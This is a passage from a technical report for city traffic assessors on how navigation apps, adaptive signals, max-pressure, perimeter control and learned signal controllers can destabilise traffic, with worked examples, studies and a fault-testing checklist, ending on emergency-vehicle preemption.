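| 1 | -10 | -70 |
| 2 | 2 | 98 |
| 3 | 0 | -137 |
| 4 | 0 | 192 |

By the seventh update, the two providers have put all 1,000 vehicles on one route. From then on, they switch all the traffic back and forth between routes, and every journey takes 20 minutes instead of 15.

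The condition for stability follows from one line of algebra. Let d be the deviation on route A and k the total number of vehicles that all providers move per minute of difference. A deviation of d makes the routes differ by d/50 minutes, because route A gains d vehicles and route B loses them. The next deviation is therefore

d − k × d/50 = d × (1 − k/50).

The deviation shrinks only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so k must be above 0 and below 100. The factor is −0.2 with one provider and −1.4 with two, so adding the second provider makes the swings grow. If k is exactly 100, the swings stay the same size. For routes whose travel times rise by a and b minutes per extra vehicle, the condition becomes 0 < k × (a + b) < 2, so k must be smaller where each extra vehicle adds more delay.

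The relevant figure for the street is the total number of vehicles that the two providers together reroute, which neither can see in its own test. This total also rises when a provider gains users, so a provider that rerouted 60 vehicles when it passed its test may reroute 120 two years later without any change to its software.

### What old data does to the limit

The calculation assumed that providers know the present split. If a single provider acts on the split from one update earlier, the next deviation is the present one minus k/50 times the previous one. Starting from two updates at 50, the provider that passed when tested alone now produces deviations of 50, -10, -70, -58, 26, 96, 64, -50 and -128. It keeps moving vehicles off route A after the imbalance has reversed, and each swing is larger than the last.

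| Age of the data | Stable if all providers together move fewer than |
|---|---|
| Current | 100 vehicles per minute of difference |
| One update old | 50 |
| Two updates old | about 31 |
| Three updates old | about 22 |

Updating more often doesn't help if the data stay equally old. With ten-minute-old data, a provider that updates every ten minutes must stay below 50 vehicles per update. If it updates every five minutes, the data are two updates old and the limit falls to about 31.

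Traffic doesn't move in steps, but a continuous model behaves similarly. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) modelled two identical roads whose drivers usually chose the one with the shorter reported time. With current information, traffic settled as long as the roads had enough capacity. When the information was delayed beyond a critical point, traffic swung more and more widely between the roads until one became congested. Drivers then crowded onto the other, and it became congested too. Simulated vehicles on a five-by-five street grid behaved in much the same way.

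Near the critical delay, each full swing lasted about a constant plus twice the delay. An assessor can look for swings of this length in traffic logs. If guidance uses data that are ten minutes old, it is a plausible cause of a swing between two roads that takes somewhat longer than 20 minutes, though signals or changes in demand could also produce one.

### When signals reward the busier road

In these examples, a road becomes slower as it fills. Adaptive signals can reverse this by giving the busier road so much extra green that it becomes faster. Suppose that 50 extra vehicles on route A now make it 0.2 minutes faster than route B. A provider that moves 60 vehicles for each minute of difference in travel time sends 12 more to route A, and the excess grows from 50 to 62, then 77, then 95. Traffic drifts onto route A without any noticeable swing between the routes.

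Researchers recognised the problem long before navigation apps. Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, count Richard Allsop's 1974 work among the first to argue that models of signals and route choice must be combined. Smith (1979), in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, then gave an example in which Webster's method, a standard way of calculating green times from measured flows, severely reduced the network's capacity once drivers could choose their routes.

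In a hypothetical example, a short one-lane road and a longer two-lane road meet at a signal, and 40 vehicles a minute can choose either. With continuous green, the short road could discharge 30 vehicles a minute and the long road 60. The signal follows the principle behind Webster's method by giving both roads the same degree of saturation, which is the ratio of traffic to capacity. For simplicity, waiting time depends only on that ratio, and the signal loses no time between greens. Drivers then wait equally long on both roads, so the short road is always faster.

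| Vehicles a minute on the short road | Vehicles a minute on the long road | Green for the short road | Degree of saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40% | 83% |
| 15 | 25 | 55% | 92% |
| 20 | 20 | 67% | 100% |

Each vehicle that moves to the short road needs twice as much green time as it did on the long one. Once more than 20 vehicles a minute use the short road, queues grow without limit. A fixed signal that gives the short road 20% of the green time could pass 54 vehicles a minute, 6 on the short road and 48 on the long one, and the queue on the short road would discourage drivers from choosing it.

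A routine signal adjustment can be the first step towards this failure. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives a version with 35 vehicles a minute, in which the two approaches start at 98.2% and 95.3% saturation. An engineer following the usual rule would give slightly more green time to the fuller approach. But this changes the delay on both roads, and therefore the routes that drivers prefer.

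Smith and Mounce (2011) found a simple network that becomes unstable and unpredictable under the same equal-saturation rule, through a pitchfork bifurcation. In the standard form of this bifurcation, a balanced state stops being stable, and a small chance event can decide which of two lopsided states the system moves to.

### Why repeated optimisation can make traffic worse

Maher and Akçelik (1975), in *The re-distributional Effects of an area Traffic Control Policy*, showed that a network's performance can gradually worsen when engineers repeatedly optimise signals for present traffic and drivers then switch to their new fastest routes. Dickson (1981), in *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings*, confirmed with a small example that this intuitive method can increase total travel time. The engineer reduces delay on the routes drivers use today. Each driver then shortens their own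 journey without counting the delay added to everybody else's, and this added delay can exceed what the engineer saved.

*A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of downtown Denver. Over 60 days, simulated drivers could change their routes or stop driving. The signals ran fixed plans each day, and the researchers compared ways of updating those plans at 28 junctions. One powerful search method did worse when rerun every 15 days than when run only once. Small daily adjustments gave the best and steadiest results, with average delays of 20 seconds or less at 27 of the 28 junctions on the last day. They still worked well when the researchers added errors to the demand and routing data used to calculate them. The researchers developed the daily adjustment method themselves and have not reported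 a trial on real streets.

Signal designers can also choose a rule that takes rerouting into account. Smith's P0 policy equalises saturation flow multiplied by delay across the approaches, instead of the degree of saturation. At the constructed junction, a two-minute wait on the short road and a one-minute wait on the long road would satisfy it, because 30 × 2 = 60 × 1. If the long road takes one minute longer to drive, both journeys take the same time and nobody gains by switching. Smith and colleagues proved that, under steady demand, P0 keeps travel times bounded whenever the network can carry the traffic. Their general proof does not model queues explicitly, and they leave changing demand to future work.

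They also examined a modified form of max-pressure control, which favours the approaches with the longest queues, weighted by saturation flow. In their example, drivers preferred the shortest of four routes, so the longest queue formed there and the controller gave it more and more green time. That route could not carry all the demand alone, so the queues kept growing even though the junction as a whole had enough capacity. A supplier's proof that a signal method keeps queues bounded may therefore hold only if drivers keep to their routes.

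### When traffic and route choice change together

Older models let drivers change routes from one day to the next, but apps can change a route during the trip. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) therefore models traffic and route choice as changing continuously and at the same pace. Its network has one origin and one destination. Drivers receive current information at every junction, and queues never spill back into the road behind.

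This model has an equilibrium whenever the inflow is below the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. The equilibrium is also a user equilibrium, but it is only marginally stable, so after a small disturbance traffic stays close to it and may never return.

On two identical parallel roads, congestion determines whether traffic keeps swinging from one road to the other. When both roads are congested, each discharges vehicles at full capacity, however many it holds. Drivers leave the slower road until the travel times are equal, but by then most of them are choosing the other road, which then becomes the slower one, so the swing continues indefinitely. When traffic flows freely, a fuller road discharges more vehicles, which damps the swing until it disappears.

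The swing can occur even with up-to-date data and a single provider. The model assumes that all traffic follows the same routing rule and that inflow stays constant, so the swing could be much larger or smaller on a real road. The model also leaves out the possibility that queues spill back and end in gridlock.

Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, studied what a provider could safely tell drivers. They again assumed constant inflow and one origin and destination, this time with any number of parallel roads. Drivers favour the road with the shortest announced time, but some choose others. Traffic near a free-flowing equilibrium settles there if

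steepness of the announced time < 2 × discharge response ÷ (inflow × driver responsiveness).

Steepness is how quickly the announced time changes as a road fills. Discharge response is how quickly the outflow rises with the number of vehicles on the road. As in the two-provider example, when traffic is heavier or drivers follow guidance more closely, signals must be weaker to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient for stability, but a system that fails it may still be stable. A separate condition ensures that no road attracts more traffic than it can carry.

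In a numerical example with five roads, announcing true travel times overloaded the fastest road once drivers were responsive enough. Announced times designed to meet both conditions kept all five roads flowing freely, but they were partly untrue. Under the published parameters for one such design, the fastest road takes about 3.8 time units at equilibrium, while drivers are told 6. Garjani and colleagues treat this gap as a loss of credibility and penalise it in the design. Drivers who regularly finish the trip much faster than announced may stop following the advice, which would change the responsiveness that the design depends on.

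### What has been measured on real roads

The jams in Leonia and Google's ten-city trial leave little doubt that apps can move enough traffic to matter, but neither provides a measurement of oscillation. Leonia is evidence of too much traffic in the wrong place, and Google compared whole days, so averaging would largely hide a 20-minute swing.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti compared their model with sensor data from two roughly parallel freeways in Southern California, SR-60 and I-10, on Friday 6 March 2020. They found the traffic densities consistent with the model, but the share of drivers choosing each freeway came from the model itself. One day of density data is not enough to distinguish drivers switching freeways because of an app from ordinary changes in demand or the effects of a crash. Krall and colleagues leave the size of the effect in real street networks to later research.

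An assessor should therefore record apps diverting traffic as observed, and growing oscillation between routes as a prediction from models. To measure the oscillation, a city would need minute-by-minute vehicle counts for each route, the signal timings and a record of when the advice changed. It would also need a comparison period in which the app provider reacts more slowly or not at all. Providers hold much of this data, so the city may have to make access a condition of any data-sharing agreement.

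### Forecasts that drivers act on

Navigation providers can try to compensate for old data by predicting traffic, but drivers' responses to a forecast can make it wrong. In the example with two providers, a forecast based on the current split of traffic shows route A as one minute slower than route B. When the forecast is announced, 120 vehicles switch to route B, and route A ends up 1.4 minutes faster.

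A better forecast accounts for how traffic will react to it. If both providers announce a difference of 0.29 minutes (about 18 seconds), 35 vehicles switch routes. That leaves a deviation of about 15, which makes the real difference 0.29 minutes, as announced. Repeating the calculation at each update brings traffic smoothly to equilibrium.

This requires each provider to know about the other. If each allows only for its own 60 vehicles, both announce 0.45 minutes and together move about 55 vehicles. That is 5 too many, but the swings then settle. The method still works with three such providers, but with four the swings grow again.

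Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Prediction Feedback in Multi-Route Intelligent Traffic Systems*, simulated three routes with a shared exit, where half the drivers followed a sign at the entrance. When the sign showed the travel time of the last vehicle to leave each route, flows oscillated because that time did not reflect jams that had formed behind the vehicle. Basing the sign on a simulation of the coming traffic greatly reduced the oscillations and increased flow, but average speed fell because the routes held many more vehicles.

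Forecasts worked best when made about 260 time steps ahead for three routes and 1,020 for four. A vehicle needed about 1,000 steps to drive the whole route, and Dong and colleagues conclude that prediction stops working when forecasts must be made this far ahead. City streets offer many more than four alternatives, so an assessor should ask for evidence from a network about as complex as the city's.

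### Comparing the remedies

The worked example lets us compare remedies for the pair of providers that failed:

| Remedy | Deviation after each update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider moves 40 vehicles per minute of difference instead of 60 | 50, -30, 18 | Slower response to a real change |
| The providers take turns, each using current data | 50, -10, 2 | They must coordinate their timing |
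| Only half the users receive the advice | 50, -10, 2 | The other half may miss a faster route |
| The providers jointly aim for an even split | 50, 0, 0 | They must share data, and one error affects all users |

Slower reactions are the easiest remedy to specify and test. Bianchin and Pasqualetti proved that, under some further conditions, suitably adjusting the reaction rate to congestion makes traffic in their model return to equilibrium. Averaging the data over time also weakens the reaction, but it makes the data older. In the model by Krall and colleagues, averaging increased how much traffic the roads could carry when information was very late, and reduced it when information was nearly current. A city should therefore find out how old the data are before asking a provider to average them.

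Route guidance must still react immediately to closures, because a driver heading for a flooded underpass needs new advice at once, as do the drivers behind. The provider can stop routing vehicles onto the closed road straight away and still spread the diverted vehicles over several alternatives.

Varied advice gives drivers with the same destination different routes. This matters especially for driverless fleets, which may follow instructions more uniformly than people do. In the experiment mentioned earlier, AI agents reacted almost uniformly. Krall and colleagues found that when information was late, their street grid carried the most traffic if only some drivers were informed and the rest chose at random. With the longest delay they tested, the grid could carry more traffic when everybody chose at random than when everybody used the information. When information was nearly current, however,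 leaving drivers uninformed only reduced capacity.

Planning signals and routes together addresses the drift of traffic onto one road, which slower guidance would only postpone. *Route Control-Simulation Experiments*, a study of three simulated networks with signals, found that controlling drivers' routes could save between 0 and 25% of average total journey time. The benefit depends on the network and its traffic, so there may be none. Joint planning can be as simple as agreeing which streets should receive diverted traffic and fixing the signal plans there in advance, so it does not require one central controller for both signals and routes.

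### Running the joint test

For each pair of alternative routes, the assessor can proceed as follows:

- Ask every provider and fleet operator how many vehicles it moves per minute of difference, how often it updates and how old its data are. If a provider refuses, estimate the total from traffic counts after a known delay on one route.
- Measure how travel time changes with traffic while the adaptive signals are running. If the busier road becomes faster, correct the signal policy before adjusting the guidance.
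- Compare the total reaction with the limit for the oldest data in use. A total of no more than half the limit is a reasonable starting point, since these figures are estimates and the number of app users may grow.
- Simulate all the systems together, add a temporary disturbance and check that each peak is clearly smaller than the last.

The simulation should include unequal routes. *Route guidance strategies revisited* (He, Jia and Guan, 2013) tested eight guidance methods on two simulated routes. When the routes were identical, seven methods produced nearly equal travel times on both. When drivers on one route slowed down at random more often, only the method based on average speed kept travel times nearly equal. Most of the others still sent about half the vehicles down each route.

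Testing should also include settings above and below the chosen one. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), a simulated controller diverted vehicles to a bypass to keep the number on the main road near a target. Congestion cleared when the target was 25 vehicles, but at 30 it persisted and travel times oscillated irregularly. A single run at 25 would not have shown how close the system was to failure.

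## Testing adaptive signals with faulty data and overloaded streets

The joint test of signals and route guidance assumes that detectors count correctly and that streets have room for every queue. Before-and-after studies of new signals usually assume the same, because engineers tend to measure on ordinary weekdays with working equipment. An assessor therefore has to create bad data and overloaded streets deliberately.

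### From a failed detector to a blocked junction

A vehicle-actuated signal normally ends a green after a gap of two to four seconds between detections. *Integrating Traffic Signal Performance Measures into Agency Business Processes* (Day, Bullock and colleagues, 2015) reports that if the detector fails, the controller often gives that approach the longest permitted green in every cycle as a precaution. Sometimes it gives the shortest green instead.

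Either default can fill a street with traffic. At the junction in the first worked example, the side street might carry only 200 vehicles an hour in the late morning, or 5 in each 90-second cycle. With a working detector, the controller ends the side street's green after about 13 seconds and gives the remaining 21 seconds to the main road, which can then pass about 1,300 vehicles an hour. When the detector fails, the side street gets its full 34 seconds and the main road's capacity drops back to 880 vehicles an hour.

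If the main road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, its queue now grows by 120 an hour. A 300-metre block behind the signal holds about 42 vehicles, and an ordinary red light already fills 13 of those places. The growing queue takes up the rest in about 15 minutes and then blocks the junction behind.

The shortest green does more harm at peak hours. With 600 vehicles an hour on the side street and 10 seconds of green, 15 vehicles arrive in each cycle but only 5 leave, so the 200-metre block fills in less than four minutes.

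The error can also spread through detector data. Vehicles stopped over the detectors at the upstream junction look like heavy demand, so an adaptive signal there may give more green time to traffic that cannot move.

These defaults apply only if the controller detects the fault. A delivery van parked over a loop produces the same signal as a car that never leaves, and a dead loop can look like an empty road, so a waiting driver may get no green. Many modern controllers can log detector faults, but Day and colleagues found that agencies often leave these functions unused or program them incorrectly. Someone may also deliberately feed a controller false data, so the tests should include readings that are plausible but wrong.

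### Finding faults at three in the morning

Day and colleagues searched for failed detectors in the logs of about 200 signals in Indiana. They flagged every phase that ran to its maximum green at least five times between 2 and 3 a.m., when hardly any approach has enough traffic to need it. The method also flags phases that engineers deliberately set to run long, and it misses signals that send no data. In one Indiana district, 55 of the 68 signals with detailed logging were unreachable in spring 2015.

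One of the flagged roads was US 421 in Indianapolis, which carries about 36,000 vehicles a day. At two junctions, technicians found that the cards connecting the loops to the controller were missing. They replaced or repaired seven cards along the road, at an estimated cost of $4,000.

The northbound approach at one of these junctions had working detectors, but faulty detectors on other approaches had been distorting its green times. After the repair, the share of its vehicles arriving on green rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Median northbound travel times along the whole road fell by 9% at midday and 10% in the evening peak, while traffic volumes stayed about the same.

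An assessor who inspects only the approach with the long queue could therefore miss the cause.

### What agencies learned from running adaptive signals

About 73% of the agencies in the older survey by the National Academies said they would install the same adaptive system again. Among agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions, about 90% said so, compared with 47% of those with fewer. The survey attributes the difference mainly to money, expert staff and attention from suppliers. The products have changed since then, but an assessor can still ask whether a city has the staff to keep its system working.

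A few agencies had switched their systems off. They gave little detail about why, but mentioned poor detector layout, a lack of benefits, and hardware and software problems. They also cited a combination of budget cuts, staff reassignments and construction work that removed many detectors. Another reason was that the adaptive system did not work with ramp metering, the signals that limit the rate at which vehicles enter a motorway. Such a system could work well on city streets but still fail where they meet the motorway.

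Some users called their system a black box because they struggled to explain what the signals were doing. This makes faults harder to find, since an engineer who cannot predict the correct green time may not recognise a wrong one. One agency had saved money on installation by using microwave detectors on about half its links, but they proved extremely unreliable.

In a more recent evaluation in Federal Way, Washington, mainline delay fell by 10% and mainline travel time by 6.3%, although traffic rose by 2.3%, according to the City of Federal Way's *Federal Way's Adaptive Traffic Control System*. Side-street delay fell by only 0.8%. The city had expected delay reductions of 14 to 44%.

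The travel-time gain is similar to what Indiana achieved on US 421 by repairing detectors. The roads are different, so repairs might not have been enough in Federal Way, but the similarity suggests that a fair trial should compare adaptive control with well-maintained conventional signals. Some agencies in the National Academies survey said they should have tried coordinated actuated signals first.

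Federal Way also reports 28.6% fewer collisions, but does not give the number of collisions or the length of the two periods. A fall from 7 collisions to 5 would produce the same percentage as a fall from 70 to 50, but could easily be due to chance.

The city's advice to others is mostly about upkeep. It recommends having an engineer, a signal technician and named substitutes, and warns of continuing costs for detectors. The state and the county own some of the signals, and agreements with them took three and a half years and four years, respectively.

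### Why a network can jam while half its road space is empty

The macroscopic fundamental diagram is a curve that relates the number of vehicles in a network to the network's traffic flow. Flow rises as vehicles enter an empty network, peaks at the critical density, and then falls as vehicles get in each other's way. The curve ends in gridlock, where queues block one another in a closed loop and nothing moves.

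*Macroscopic Relations of Urban Traffic Variables* (Daganzo, Gayah and Gonzales, 2010) explains why real networks jam earlier than the curve for a single street would predict. Its simplest model has two identical streets, and drivers turn from each into the other in proportion to the flow on the street they leave.

Suppose that each street's flow peaks at 750 vehicles an hour when it holds 30 vehicles per kilometre, then falls linearly to zero at 120. If both streets hold 50, each carries 583 an hour. One street then gains a vehicle per kilometre from the other by chance. Both are past their peak, so the fuller street's flow drops to 575 while the other's rises to 592. Fewer vehicles now turn out of the fuller street than turn into it, so it keeps filling.

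The drift stops only when the two flows are equal again, with 90 vehicles per kilometre on one street and 10 on the other. The total number of vehicles hasn't changed, but each street now carries 250 vehicles an hour.

| Average vehicles per kilometre | Flow if traffic stays even | Where traffic settles | Flow there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 750 an hour | 30 and 30 | 750 an hour |
| 40 | 667 | 20 and 60 | 500 |
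| 50 | 583 | 10 and 90 | 250 |
| 60 | 500 | 0 and 120 | 0 |

In the last row, the network is jammed even though one of its streets is empty. These figures are the same whatever share of drivers turn, as long as some do.

In larger simulated grids, complete gridlock became the stable state once traffic density passed a critical value. That value was considerably higher when the grid offered alternative routes and some drivers avoided congestion, so rerouting can protect a crowded network, though it can also destabilise signals.

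### When adaptive signals stop helping

A signal that gives more green to the fuller approach counters this drift by moving vehicles out of crowded streets and into emptier ones. Gayah, Gao and Nagle (2014), in *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability*, found that locally adaptive signals help in moderate congestion but have little or no effect when congestion is heavy. By then, the full street ahead usually blocks vehicles from moving. If the next block has room for three vehicles, only three can pass during a 40-second green.

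Adaptive signals at the edge of a crowded district can make its congestion worse. Traffic there is often still flowing, so the signals let in vehicles that the centre has no room for (Keyvan-Ekbatani, Gao and colleagues, 2019, *Traffic-responsive signals combined with perimeter control*).

Tests in light traffic may favour a design that fails under load. *Slower but Faster* (2026) reports simulations in which a priority rule replaced traffic signals. On one street network, the rule matched the signals' peak flow with lower delays. On another, circulating streams of vehicles blocked one another until no vehicle could enter, and the rule could not break the deadlock. Fixed-time and actuated signals were less efficient in light traffic, but they still carried 129 to 276 vehicles an hour at densities above 40 vehicles per kilometre.

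### Max-pressure control and its guarantee

Max-pressure control takes the street ahead into account. For each movement, the controller subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting at the signal, and multiplies the difference by the rate at which the movement can discharge. It adds up the results for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest total. If discharge rates are equal, 20 vehicles waiting to enter a road with a queue of 5 take precedence over 18 waiting to enter a road with a queue of 12.

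Researchers adapted the method from radio networks, and it comes with a mathematical proof. Using only data from its own approaches and exits, each junction helps keep every queue in the network bounded, at any demand that the network is able to serve. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, list the assumptions of the original version:

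- Vehicles that leave one queue join the next immediately, with no travel time in between.
- Every queue has unlimited room.
- Each turning movement has its own queue, although real lanes often mix vehicles going straight ahead with vehicles that turn.
- The share of drivers who make each turn stays fixed, although it changes with incidents and route guidance.

The second assumption fails when roads fill up, which is when a city most needs the guarantee. Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013) proved in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* that the controller can then give green to traffic that cannot move. Suppose 40 vehicles on road A are waiting to enter road B, which is full with 20, and 10 vehicles on road C are waiting to enter road D, which holds 12 and has room for more. The controller subtracts the number of vehicles on the road ahead from the number waiting. This gives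 20 for road A and zero for road C, because a negative difference counts as zero. The controller therefore gives green to road A, where nobody can move, and keeps road C at red. Both queues grow, and in the worst case the blockage spreads until the network is deadlocked.

Gregoire and colleagues address this by measuring how full each road is relative to its capacity. A full road then always exerts the maximum pressure, so the controller no longer prioritises traffic trying to enter it. They proved that a junction using this rule keeps moving vehicles whenever any movement has both a queue and room ahead. This is weaker than the original guarantee, which still holds only if the roads are long enough never to come close to filling.

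Information about the street ahead is still useful. *Simple abstract models to study stability of urban networks* (2023) reports that controllers using data from both sides of a junction avoid gridlock better than those that use only data on approaching traffic.

Max-pressure control also depends on accurate queue counts. In simulations in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the method performed much worse as detectors missed more vehicles. The share of vehicles missed on an affected lane mattered much more than the number of lanes affected. A version that also used data from connected vehicles was less affected by missed vehicles. Tests should therefore include detectors that miss many vehicles but still appear to work, as well as detectors that fail completely.

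### Limiting entry to a crowded district

Perimeter control, also called gating, keeps the number of vehicles in a district below the critical value. A computer estimates how many vehicles are inside and shortens the green lights for entering traffic as the number approaches a target.

Suppose the streets in the earlier table are 10 kilometres long in total. Their flow peaks when they hold 300 vehicles, so the city sets a target of 280. If 1,500 vehicles an hour want to enter and only 1,200 leave, the signals at the edge have to hold back 300 an hour. After 20 minutes, 100 vehicles are waiting outside. In a single lane, they form a queue about 700 metres long.

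Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of Chania, Greece. Entry limits improved speed and delay more than adaptive signals did. Combining the two worked better still, because adaptive signals let the district hold more vehicles before it became congested, which shortened the queues at its edge. According to earlier work by Daganzo, even the drivers who wait at the edge can save time.

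Entry limits have no general guarantee like the one for max-pressure control. The target assumes that the curve relating flow to density stays the same from day to day, but Daganzo and colleagues showed that unequal streets can carry different flows at the same density. Detectors count the vehicles inside the district, so a fault could let it overfill unnoticed. Vehicles held outside also need space to queue. Before approving an entry limit, an assessor should map where the longest expected queue would end and check that it stays clear of fire stations, hospital entrances and railway crossings.

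### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software tries out signal phases in a simulator, receives a score such as the reduction in waiting time, and adjusts its rule to raise the score. The controllers at a city's many junctions often learn at the same time, which creates a difficulty that a single learner doesn't have.

Suppose junction A has learned to start its green 22 seconds after junction B, because that is when B's traffic arrives. Junction B is also learning, and it now starts its main-road green 15 seconds later. Its traffic therefore reaches A at a different time, and A's learned timing no longer fits, even though neither demand nor the road has changed. When A adapts, it changes the traffic that reaches its own neighbours, so each controller keeps learning about conditions that the others are altering.

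Freezing the rules before installation removes this source of change and gives the assessor a fixed product to test. If the controllers keep learning on the street, the results apply only to the version the assessor tested.

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, simulated blocked lanes and drivers who slowed down, changed lanes or rerouted. They trained controllers on an artificial grid without incidents, then introduced some. Average travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 with independent learners. It rose by about 60 seconds with learners that used a pressure-based score, and by about 25 with a hierarchical design in which manager agents direct groups of junctions. However, the hierarchical design had longer travel times before the incidents.

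On networks modelled on two German cities, the ranking depended on the streets. These are average travel times in seconds from training runs, with each learned controller trained separately for each condition:

| Controller | Cologne corridor, normal | Cologne corridor, incidents | Ingolstadt region, normal | Ingolstadt region, incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 76 | 117 | 295 | 309 |
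| Max-pressure | 129 | 190 | 551 | 551 |
| Independent learners | 92 | 150 | 243 | 263 |
| Pressure-based learners | 111 | 179 | 285 | 307 |
| Hierarchical learners | 88 | 127 | 253 | 282 |

In the Cologne corridor, the fixed plan beat every learned controller in both conditions, but in Ingolstadt all three learned controllers were at least slightly faster than the fixed plan. Max-pressure control did worse in Ingolstadt than choosing phases at random, which took 327 seconds in normal traffic. A supplier's result from one city is therefore weak evidence for another. Controllers trained in normal traffic often coped better with new incidents than controllers trained on earlier incidents, so training on incidents wasn't a reliable remedy.

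The evidence on unusual demand is more encouraging but narrower. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller at one simulated junction cut delay by 11 to 31%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated signals. After training on several demand patterns, it still outperformed the actuated signals on very different patterns that were not in its training. The experiment did not include failed sensors or neighbouring junctions.

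Moving a controller from simulator to street introduces further differences. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each type separately on ten networks from five real locations. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and tested them in a second, altered to stand in for the street. Every type of difference worsened performance, and late commands worsened it most. The controllers chose a phase every 10 seconds, but the altered environment carried out each choice 20 to 60 seconds later. Software that predicted what traffic would be like when the command took effect recovered most of the loss.

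Failed detectors had the smallest median effect of the sensing faults, even though the tests disabled each lane's detector with a probability of 5 to 70%. But attempts to make the controllers more robust to these failures often made performance worse, and even the best method tested could lengthen journeys compared with doing nothing. The largest losses tended to occur on the most congested networks, which is a good reason to test faults and overload together. Al Rafi and colleagues left out pedestrians.

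Software can also try to reconstruct missing data. In *MDRC* (2026), researchers took a morning-peak record from a real junction, disabled half the detector channels and estimated their readings from the rest. They also connected the software to a commercial controller, with a separate device that checked each recommended phase against the timing rules before passing it on. This check can block a green that breaks the rules, but it cannot detect that a permitted green is too long or too short for the traffic. Reconstructed readings may be least accurate on an unusual day, so an assessor should repeat the test with data from a road closure or a major event.

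### The test list

Each test should compare the adaptive signals with the city's stored plan under the same fault and demand, because the stored plan is often the fallback mode. The overload tests should run in a simulator that lets queues block the junctions behind them. The detector tests, like those for the inventory, can start on a workbench. Engineers should agree on the failure thresholds before they see any results.

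| Condition | How to produce it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dead detector | Disconnect one detector on each approach in turn | No alarm within the agreed time, or a waiting vehicle gets no green |
| Blocked detector | Hold the detector's signal on, as a parked van would | The approach keeps its longest green all night and nobody is alerted |
| Missed vehicles | Delete 10, 30 and 50% of detections in the simulator | A queue reaches the junction behind, although the stored plan would have prevented it |
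| Late commands | Delay each phase change by 20 and then 60 seconds | Delay is worse than under the stored plan, or queues keep growing |
| Full street ahead | Block one exit in the simulator | The blocked movement keeps getting green for more than one cycle while another movement could use it |
| Overloaded network | Raise demand in steps until flow falls, then return it to normal | Flow drops to almost nothing, or traffic doesn't recover within the agreed time |
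| Entry limit in force | Run the longest expected peak | The outside queue reaches a protected entrance or crossing |
| Unfamiliar incident | Close lanes at places and times not used in training, and let drivers reroute | The learned controller does worse than the stored plan |
| Fault during overload | Repeat the detector tests just below the critical density | The fault pushes the network into gridlock |

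## Giving emergency vehicles priority at signals

Preemption interrupts even a well-tested signal plan to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light. This takes green time from other traffic and puts the junction out of step with neighbouring junctions. An assessor needs to know whether the green arrives in time, even when two vehicles request it at once, and how long the junction takes to recover.

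### A preemption second by second

A junction can detect an emergency vehicle by a flashing infrared light on its roof, a radio signal, its GPS position or its siren. *Preferential Treatment*, a 2015 chapter of the National Academies' signal timing manual, reported that infrared was the most widely used method. Infrared needs a clear line of sight, so a bend in the road, foliage or bad weather can block it. Siren detection needs no extra equipment on the vehicle, but gives less precise control over when the signals respond.

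Suppose an ambulance is travelling at 50 km/h along the side street towards the junction in the first worked example. The main road has a green light, pedestrians are crossing the side street, and 11 vehicles are waiting at the side street's red light.

| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The detector picks up the ambulance 490 metres away |
| 2 | The controller accepts the request |
| 2–14 | Pedestrians finish crossing the side street |
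| 14–18 | The main road has yellow |
| 18–20 | All directions have red |
| 20 | The side street gets green and its queue starts to move |
| 35 | The ambulance would reach the stop line if the road were empty |
| 42 | The last queued vehicle has left and the ambulance crosses |
| 42–48 | The side street gets yellow, then all directions have red |
| 48 | The main road gets green again |

The light has been green for 15 seconds when the ambulance should arrive, but the queue still delays it by 7 seconds unless drivers pull over. Earlier detection would help. The 490-metre range matches the 1,600 feet used in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Plano, Texas, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* (2006). St Paul, Minnesota, detects vehicles up to 2,300 feet away, which gives about 50 seconds' warning at the same speed. The city also requires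 two seconds of continuous detection, so that a vehicle turning on a nearby parallel street is less likely to trigger the signals by accident. With a long range, however, crossing traffic may wait for an ambulance that slows down or turns off before it reaches the junction.

Pedestrian clearance is the longest part of the delay before an emergency vehicle gets a green light. The National Academies advise keeping it at its normal length, although the 2009 edition of the US traffic control manual allowed exceptions. In Plano and Fairfax County, the controller grants a request only after the pedestrian phase has finished.

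When the ambulance has left, the controller moves to its exit phases, the movements that engineers have chosen to serve first (in the example, the main road). If the engineers leave this setting empty, as some agencies do, nobody can be certain which movement will go next. The junction then has to return to coordination with the neighbouring signals, which kept to their timetable while it paused. The controller runs longer or shorter cycles until the offset is correct again, which can take one to five cycles.

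### Which vehicles need preemption

Signal priority makes smaller changes. The controller can hold a green for a few extra seconds to let a bus through, or shorten the other phases so that the bus gets its green sooner. Priority stays within the coordinated cycle, so the signals don't need to recover afterwards. Holding a green causes much less delay than starting one early.

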